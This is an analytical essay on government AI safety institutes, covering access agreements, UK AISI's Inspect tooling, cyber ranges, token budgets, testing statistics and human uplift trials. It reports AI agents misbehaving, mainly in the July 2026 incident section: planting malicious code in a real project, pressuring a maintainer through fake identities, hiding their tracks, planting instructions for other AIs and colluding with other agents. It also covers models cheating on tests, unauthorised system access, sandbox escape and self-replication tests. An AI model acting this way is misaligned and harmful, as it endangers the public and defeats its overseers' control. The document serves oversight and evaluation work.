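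The government says the framework is voluntary. In the order, Trump ruled out reading it as authority for any mandatory licence or clearance, and HSF Kramer reported that the administration had repeatedly emphasised this. Calling the framework a licence is also legally difficult. Just Security argued that the government could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and the order relies on none. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law instead. EFF, the digital rights group, objected to the ban on Anthropic partly because other models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary system. This difference in treatment makes the policy look arbitrary, but it is also evidence against the idea that every frontier model needs a licence.

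After June, an American developer had good reason to think that refusing a request could cost it weeks of sales. That is strong pressure, but two cases within a month don't establish a licensing system, which would normally have published criteria and a way to apply. Companies may have some of these details privately. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and De Mooy (2026) criticised the secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

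The ban also showed that UK AISI needs the American government not to object to its testing, as well as the goodwill of American companies. As worded, the ban covered the institute's British staff, so for a time Anthropic could not lawfully have let them test either model. The unpublished framework may create a similar problem. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

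### Whether dependence keeps the institutes quiet

A company that dislikes an institute's findings can delay access to its next model, withhold the version without safeguards, or end the agreement. An institute that lost early access would have much less to tell ministers. Managers at the institutes therefore have a reason to avoid questions that would embarrass a developer, even if nobody orders them to.

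UK AISI's published work is hard to square with a simple version of this worry, in which an institute avoids subjects that might displease OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2024 report on Sonnet included safeguard results that, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, revealed significant shortcomings. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack during one of its own tests.

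Criticism did not end the access either. OpenAI supplied GPT-5.5 after UK AISI had spent much of 2025 breaking OpenAI's safeguards. Companies benefit from these tests, which give them free work by skilled attackers and draw on a government's knowledge of real threats. A developer that suddenly stopped cooperating would also have to explain why, and in the United States, after June 2026, it might have to worry about export controls.

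Still, most of these findings concern faults that a company can promise to fix. In both 2024 reports, the institutes expressly declined to answer the most awkward question, which is whether a company should release a particular model at all. They may answer it in private, but the public can't tell how blunt they are if they do.

CAISI is harder to judge than UK AISI. Since the o1 report, NIST has listed assessments only of Chinese models, which it can assess without any company's permission. CAISI may be protecting its relations with American companies, its political leaders may care most about competition with China, or it may be sending its findings on American models straight to security agencies. The public record isn't enough to tell which of these explains the pattern. It also doesn't show why UK AISI's biology results from 2024 are missing. The institute may have held them back for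 security or to spare Anthropic.

There is even less public record of tests that never took place. A developer that refuses to supply a version of a model without safeguards doesn't have to tell anybody, and neither does an institute that decides not to ask for one. UK AISI could publish a list of the models it asked for, the versions it received and how many days it had with each. The list would not help an attacker, and it would show whether access got worse after a critical report.

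## Open-source test software and secure test environments

Outsiders can check much of the software that produces an institute's scores, though not which version of an unreleased model a company has lent it. UK AISI open-sourced its testing framework, Inspect, in May 2024. The institute uses Inspect for many of its evaluations of frontier models, and several outside groups now run their own tests on it.

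### How an Inspect test works

A test in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and each run produces a log. The dataset is a list of tasks. Each task has an input for the model and usually a target, which is the correct answer or a description of one.

The solver is the procedure that turns the input into an answer. The simplest solver sends a question to the model and collects the reply. In an example from AISI's documentation, the solver asks the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, then has the model criticise and revise it. For an agent, the solver also supplies tools and lets the model keep working until it answers or reaches a limit. Testers can set that limit in messages, seconds or tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

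The scorer compares the answer with the target. A simple comparison is enough for a number or a name. For longer answers, AISI provides a scorer that uses a second model to grade the reply. This is inexpensive, but the grader makes mistakes, and the institute has published a statistical method for measuring how reliable such graders are. The log records the whole exchange, including each step the agent took.

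Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can answer questions about sales records by running code. The dataset has five tasks, each with a small database and a question, such as which customer spent the most in March. The solver gives the model a command line and up to 30 messages. The scorer gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Models often act differently on different attempts, so the tester runs each task four times.

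| Task (invented data) | Correct, first runs | Correct, after a repair to task 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The first score is 60%. The tester then reads the log for task 5 and finds that the database never loaded, so the model had no records to search. The tester repairs the task and runs it again, and the score rises to 75%. Without the log, the fault would have looked like a weakness in the model.

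The 75% is also less certain than it would be if the 20 runs were independent. In that case, the standard error, a measure of how far chance might have shifted the result, would be about 10 percentage points. But the runs are four attempts at each of five tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If the tester wants to know how good the model is at such tasks in general, the sample is effectively five tasks, and the standard error is about 14 points. Endless repeats of the same five tasks would only reduce it to about 11, so the tester would need to write more tasks to reduce it further.

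The scoring rule can change the result even more. In the repaired test, the model solved all five tasks at least once but only two every time, so the tester could honestly report 100%, 75% or 40%. The 100% figure matters to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 40% figure to a company that wants a dependable assistant.

### Shared tests and their users

In November 2024, UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. The collection began with dozens of tests and had more than 200 by June 2026, covering coding, reasoning, general knowledge, agent tasks and image understanding. AISI said testers lacked shared standards of measurement, and that the collection included most of the tests developers commonly report results for. People who doubt a company's published score can therefore often run the same test themselves.

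Only pre-approved contributors can now submit code changes to the *Inspect Evals* collection, according to its project page. Everyone else can list their own tests in a public register, or report a fault and upload logs that show it.

The best evidence of who uses Inspect is AISI's June 2026 announcement of an engineering playbook, which describes the rest of its testing setup. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, saying that some of the features would have taken it months to build. METR has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to the main package. AISI said other government institutions also use Inspect but didn't name them. AISI naturally picked satisfied users for a launch announcement, but Apollo and METR are serious testers able to write their own software. AISI named no frontier AI developer as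 a user, so it is unclear how much companies rely on Inspect for internal tests.

Shared software makes results easier to compare because two teams can use the same prompts, tools, limits and scoring rule. If their scores differ, they can compare logs and look for the step where the runs diverged. If each team used its own private software, they would first have to work out whether the difference came from the model or from the software. Even with Inspect, one team may allow 30 messages and the other 300, or they may use different models as graders, so a score is still hard to interpret without its settings.

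A team needs more than Inspect, and the playbook covers places to run untrusted code, a system for auditing and paying for calls to model providers, and the supercomputing needed to run the largest open-weight models. UK AISI published the code for these parts only where it could, but the descriptions should still save a new institute a lot of work.

### Sandboxes and transcripts

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explained in August 2025 that the institute runs agents' commands in a sandbox to keep the agents from doing real damage. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits access to outside systems. When the model is closed, only its commands run in the sandbox, not the model itself.

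In March 2026, UK AISI also introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for whether agents can break out of a common type of sandbox. A month later, it described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Agents that can infer such details about their environment may also recognize that they are being tested.

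UK AISI has also released two open-source tools that help testers find out how an agent reached its result, since nobody can read the whole record of a long run. Testers use Inspect Scout to analyse large numbers of transcripts. Transect, released in October 2026, helps them follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. They need to check because a summary can contain errors that nobody notices without going back to the original.

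### What stays private

UK AISI publishes its software much more freely than its most sensitive tests. One reason is that developers train models on text from the web, so a model may have seen a published question along with its answer. A high score may then show only that the model has memorized the answer. The well-known tests in Inspect Evals are the easiest to repeat but also the most exposed to this problem.

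Some tasks are also dangerous to publish. A good test of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon might reveal which steps matter most. Government tests may also draw on classified knowledge.

The institute also has to keep the logs secret because a full log contains the questions and often the model's answers. It therefore can't publish the best evidence for a sensitive result without revealing the test. It can publish a few sample tasks and share the rest with other governments or trusted auditors.

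### The incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test machines through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, staff began checking within minutes. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website for sharing and developing software.

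The institute had been comparing a new cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, with an older one. It asked seven models, over a total of 122 runs, to find a protected piece of data inside the network. It gave the models open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing, because it wanted to measure the most a capable attacker could do with the models.

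In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get its malicious code into the open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

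The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in a secure, isolated environment. In other cases, an agent planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them, and left public messages offering to work with agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

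The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributed nine of those runs to Mythos 5, so the other was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

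Mythos 5 took such actions in about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Agents reused what earlier agents had left on the internet, so the runs were not independent. The institute had also set up some tasks incorrectly.

Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, three days before the alert, and the institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Its investigation found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. The institute acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

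Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That seems unlikely here because UK AISI doesn't sell models and had to admit to poor monitoring, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules.

### Why the agents acted as they did

The agents were trying to complete the task, and several mistakes by the institute encouraged them to go outside it. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules. The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement.

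The faulty prompts don't fully explain the incident, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agents used the internet connection that the institute had given them, and none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. A stronger sandbox with the same open connection would therefore not have prevented the incident.

It was harder to establish whether Mythos 5 had treated its targets as real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found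 similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

This weakens the most charitable explanation, that the model mistook real people for characters in a test. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knowingly set out to harm anyone in July, because a model's answers under questioning may not reflect what drove its behaviour during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, mentioning a simulation could excuse almost any bad test result.

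### The pause and the new controls

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. On 1 October 2026, it announced that it had made those changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation activity (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Staff at the institute must now justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas cyber testers previously granted it by default. The institute also planned detailed controls on what agents in its cyber ranges could reach. It introduced live monitoring, designed to flag or block actions outside the task as they happen, and reviewed its test design, including checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm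 whether or not the models behave as expected.

These controls could make the tests less realistic. A real attacker can download whatever tools are available, so an agent with restricted access may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. The institute can reduce this problem by supplying approved tools inside the test environment, but its staff have to guess in advance what an agent will need. Comparisons with scores from before the pause will also need care. However, restricted access hasn't made the tests too hard for the newest models. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range the institute had built.

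Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four similar failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. UK AISI has promised to audit its own past evaluations, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a quick search might miss incidents.

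In October 2026, after UK AISI had announced its new controls, agents in another organisation's tests probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reported that the agents had accessed no private data. The following month, the Australian government published guidance for testers, *Securing AI testing environments*. It recommends short-lived credentials and practice shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. UK AISI would be unwise to rely on a prompt telling agents to leave real people alone, because Mythos 5 attacked in simulations even when it could say that real people would suffer.

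## Building and scoring tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability testers start with a harm and produce a score that a minister or a company may act on. Most of the choices they make along the way can change that score. UK AISI has explained its choices most fully for hacking, which is also the easiest of the serious harms to test, because a program can check whether a break-in worked and nobody has to handle a pathogen.

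### From a harm to a set of tasks

In early 2024 AISI listed misuse among its testing priorities and set out when a model would need testing, including after a major update, after it gained a new tool such as web search, or after outsiders found a way to draw more capability from it. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model's trained parameters stay the same.

The scenario of a criminal using AI to break into a company is too broad to score, so testers divide it into skills. UK AISI's short cyber tasks cover finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Most follow the format of a capture-the-flag contest, in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a small target system. The model succeeds if it retrieves the flag, so scoring needs no human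 or AI judge.

The institute has 96 of these tasks and uses a fixed set of 70 for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades the 70 tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them.

| Level | Typical person who could solve it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
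| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The definitions of the levels are less fixed than the labels suggest. In its 2025 trends report, AISI described apprentice level as less than a year of experience. The top level has only eight tasks, so a single task that happens to suit a model can raise its score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

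Testers then measure people on the same tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It can use these times to convert a model's success rates into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The human data are weakest for the longest tasks, which now matter most. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and the institute has few human timings for them.

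### How much the model may spend

The testers also decide which tools the model gets and how many tokens it may use. UK AISI has used a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt for comparisons over time, 50 million for harder short tasks and 100 million for its longer simulations.

Until late 2025 the token cap made little difference, because models tended to lose track or get stuck well before they reached it. Then UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each tested newer models with far higher caps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the cap doubled.

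AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Its success rate rises 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings in the number of tokens, or between five and six points per doubling. If the pattern held, another doubling to 100 million would bring the rate to about 35%. Each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before, so testers have no obvious point at which to stop.

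*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 12 models and seven sets of tasks, five of them outside cyber. On the short cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On other tasks, the effect of a larger token budget varied widely. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million added nearly 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while almost doubling an already large budget on a software-engineering test added 0.3 points. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, partly by solving hard tasks that older models could not solve at all.

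A fixed token limit therefore underestimates some models more than others, usually the newest. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported that this is partly because the tokens a model needs rise with the time a human expert would need. A limit that is ample for a ten-minute task may end a ten-hour task before the model has made much progress.

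McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish a curve instead of a single score. For each budget *t*, the curve shows the share of runs that solved the task within *t* tokens. If the curve is flat at the right, a larger budget probably wouldn't help under that setup. If it is still climbing, the testers have found only a lower limit on what the model can do. METR (2026), which is outside government, similarly accepts a plain score when a larger budget hardly changes it, but otherwise wants the measure to account for the budget.

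The generous protocol behind these curves allows up to 999 submissions per run and gives credit if any is right. In one version, the model learns immediately whether it has succeeded. This scoring seems fair for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but it is less fair for a medical question, where a patient given several different answers doesn't know which one to trust.

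UK AISI accepts the complaint about its own cap, and wrote in its article on time horizons that the 2.5-million-token limit "understates what frontier models can do". It keeps the limit because the best models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon, and because changing the limit would prevent comparison with older models. Tests with this cap are a reasonable way to follow progress over several years, but a poor basis for deciding how dangerous one new model is. The cap does not distort every comparison, though. When AISI repeated its study of open-weight models with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

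McFadyen and colleagues pointed out that tests with small budgets are useful because they show what someone with little money could do. But cost is a weak reason to test only with small budgets. UK AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, though the total grows because a good estimate takes many tasks and several runs of each.

### Trying hard enough

Elicitation also depends on the scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. UK AISI uses a fairly simple scaffold for its time horizons, which is another reason those figures are low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone gives no information about whether better engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

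Transcripts help testers tell a fixable fault from a real limit. A real limit is more likely when the model has tried every sensible idea. In July 2025 AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments. A reported failure would be easier to trust if the testers also said how many hours they had spent trying to get the model to succeed.

Scores can also be too high. AISI has found that models sometimes exploit a flaw in the test to complete a task without the skill the test was meant to measure.

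### What three successes in ten runs can establish

Testers report a success rate over repeated runs. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of that rate is

SE = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

For three successes in ten runs, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14.5 percentage points. The usual rule of thumb, two standard errors either side of the observed rate, gives a range from 1% to 59%. This rule is crude with so few runs, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

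Three successes in ten runs show that the model can do the task, but not dependably. A model with a true success rate of 90% would succeed three or fewer times in only about one set of ten runs in 100,000. But the result is consistent with a wide range of lower success rates, so it doesn't establish whether an attacker should expect to succeed on the second try or the tenth.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppose one model succeeds in three of ten attempts and another in six. The standard error of the difference is about 21 percentage points, so the 30-point gap is less than one and a half standard errors. Two models that each had a true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

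The testers would need 84 runs to reduce the standard error to five percentage points at a 30% success rate. A 100-million-token run of one of UK AISI's simulated attacks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 84 runs would cost a little over $7,000, which an institute with UK AISI's budget can easily afford. As in the sales-records example, though, more runs on one network can't replace runs on other networks.

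The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which fails when agents build on each other's work, as they did in UK AISI's July incident. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes another case, in which one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against a target. Testers have to reset everything between runs, or the later runs will look better than they should. UK AISI has published two statistical tools. HiBayES handles grouped results, such as repeated runs of one task, and optstop keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already good enough.

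### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Short tasks test skills one at a time, but a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges. The first well-known one, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers can record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes, so a model that completes most of the steps doesn't score zero.

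Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level short tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

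GPT-5.5 came soon afterwards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it scored 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had published a score for Mythos Preview that was more than four points higher. That difference is larger than the gap between the two models, so these scores should not be used to rank them.

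The table shows how many times these models fully completed The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. It also includes the later Zero Energy range. The intervals are exact and use the same calculation as above.

| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
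| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer Mythos checkpoint could have beaten the older one on The Last Ones by luck. Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because the older checkpoint never completed it. But the older checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the test hardly measured whether it could attack industrial equipment.

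UK AISI said in April that the result showed Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test networks had planted weaknesses, nobody was defending them, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### Zero Energy

The institute then set out to build a harder range, and spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the new range differs from The Last Ones mainly in that it has stronger security controls and its builders planted no route through it.

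GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each got through the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by Henry de Zoete, who leads the institute: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The quickest run took five hours and cost about $50.

The typical run took longer. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models always succeeded, so their success rates can't separate them, but the newer model used less than half the time and money. Token caps also matter, because under the 50 million that UK AISI allows on its harder short tasks, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have counted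 as failures.

Leaving out a planted route makes the test more realistic, but it also makes failure ambiguous. When a model fails on The Last Ones, the testers know that a solution exists and that the model missed it. If they had tried only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, they could not have known whether the model was too weak or the task was impossible. The two later models succeeded, which showed that the task was possible.

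How the models won matters at least as much as the count. According to the institute, the models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Defenders can counter a model that only replays known techniques by installing the right updates, but a model that can do security research may find something new.

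The institute listed many limits to the result, some of them serious. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. A fault in the range's router gave the models an easier start than the designers intended. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was small, had no real users, and used none of the cloud services most companies now rely on.

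Above all, Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, that could notice an intruder and remove it, although the automatic protection on its machines was a real improvement on The Last Ones. RAND has argued that cyber tests need such active defenders. A competent security team would have a good deal of time to react to a 15-hour attack, but many organisations have no such team at night, and plenty have none at all.

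Other limits mean the tests may have understated what the models can do. Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent might have improved the results, and the institute did not measure how much the models could help a skilled attacker. It considered the evidence strong enough to support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. That seems right to me, because all 23 completed runs on a hardened network succeeded, which leaves very little doubt about the underlying skill. There is still real doubt about attacks on well-run organisations, because the tests included no defenders.

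### Tests that become too easy

Zero Energy took five months to build, and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in four days. The Last Ones had not stayed difficult for much longer. No model had finished it before April 2026, but by July, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of the simulation.

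The short tasks are also too easy to measure the limits of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even under the cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once the testers removed the cap. Scores like these let the institute set a lower bound on a model's time horizon, but not estimate how far the model exceeds it.

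Outside testers have the same problem. David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI agents to probe defences, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that its agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He said that existing tests covered only the "bare bones" of the skills involved and were far from measuring what a model could do in a real environment. Slater has a commercial interest in saying so, but his complaint is consistent with what the institute reported.

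A test can't show how far models have advanced if every model fails it or every new model passes it. A single generation of OpenAI models took Zero Energy from a test that every model failed to one that every new model passes. Ranges with several levels of defence would probably stay useful for longer, because testers could see how many levels each model got past. They would also take longer to build, and UK AISI is already building more slowly than the models improve.

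### Biology, chemistry and self-replication

For biology and chemistry, testers mostly test knowledge, because they cannot let a model carry out the harm in a simulation. They use automatically scored question sets like those AISI described in 2024. That spring, AISI used more than 600 private questions written by experts, and several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. The comparison with experts shows how hard the questions are, as timing does for cyber tasks.

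Short questions are quick to run but leave out much of what a scientist does. The institute therefore added long-form tasks, in which a model writes a complete answer, such as a plan for an experiment, and graders mark it against criteria set by specialists. These tasks are closer to real work, but their scores depend more on the grader. Neither kind of test can show whether a novice following the model's instructions would succeed in a laboratory. Finding that out requires a trial with people.

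One feared capability is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without permission. In April 2025 AISI released RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tasks covering four stages of self-replication: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested at the time, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when given only the hardest versions of the tasks.

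Success at least once in ten attempts is a low bar. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *q*, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which passes 50% when *q* is only about 7%. This scoring suits a danger that needs to happen only once, if failed attempts have no consequences and nobody notices them. But a model trying to escape would have to get through all four stages, and testing the parts separately doesn't show how often it would do that. The researchers concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though they could already do many of the component tasks. Those models are now several generations old, and according to the institute's trends report of December 2025, the success rate on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% to over 40% in two years.

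## Experiments with human participants

Written biology tests do not measure how well a person could use the model's help. A novice may not know which questions to ask, may misread a correct answer, or may ruin the sample even with good instructions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), but it was unclear how much this would help someone who had never worked in a laboratory.

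Researchers can use a randomised trial to measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. They recruit participants, randomly assign each one to work with or without the model, and compare how well the two groups do on the same task. If participants chose their own group, the AI group might do better simply because keener or more skilled people had joined it. The group without AI usually keeps ordinary internet access, because anyone planning harm can already use a search engine.

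### Measuring uplift

In such a trial, uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Suppose 160 people attempt a task, half of them with AI. In the AI group 24 of 80 succeed (30%), and in the other group 16 of 80 (20%), so the uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

SE = √( 0.3 × 0.7 / 80 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 80 ) ≈ 6.8 percentage points

That gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 23 points. The trial is therefore consistent with both AI making no difference and AI doubling the success rate. With 640 people and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 17 points, and the researchers could be fairly confident that AI had helped.

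Some researchers report a ratio instead, which can sound more dramatic. In the example, AI users succeed 1.5 times as often as the others. Their odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 24/56, compared with 16/64 for the others, so the odds ratio is 1.7.

In a trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, 157 people attempted three simulated cyberattacks, and half of the participants had help from AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills, but the estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. An 18-point gain would worry a security official if it were real, but the trial was too small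 to establish whether it was, especially after the researchers divided the participants by skill.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so AI may have helped them start more than finish. Half of the AI users also had requests refused because of safeguards, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured how much the products helped with their safeguards on, and an attacker with a working jailbreak might have got more help.

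### Novices in the laboratory

UK AISI's clearest published result on biology comes from a writing task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions), compared with people using only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But an odds ratio alone doesn't show how many more people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, and if 50% had, about 82%.

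Carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one, but AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model to help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no success rates, and the link between heavier use and success is weak evidence that the model helped, because the most determined participants may have asked more questions and also worked harder in the lab. AISI said it hoped to publish more of these results, but it had posted no fuller account on its blog by late November 2026.

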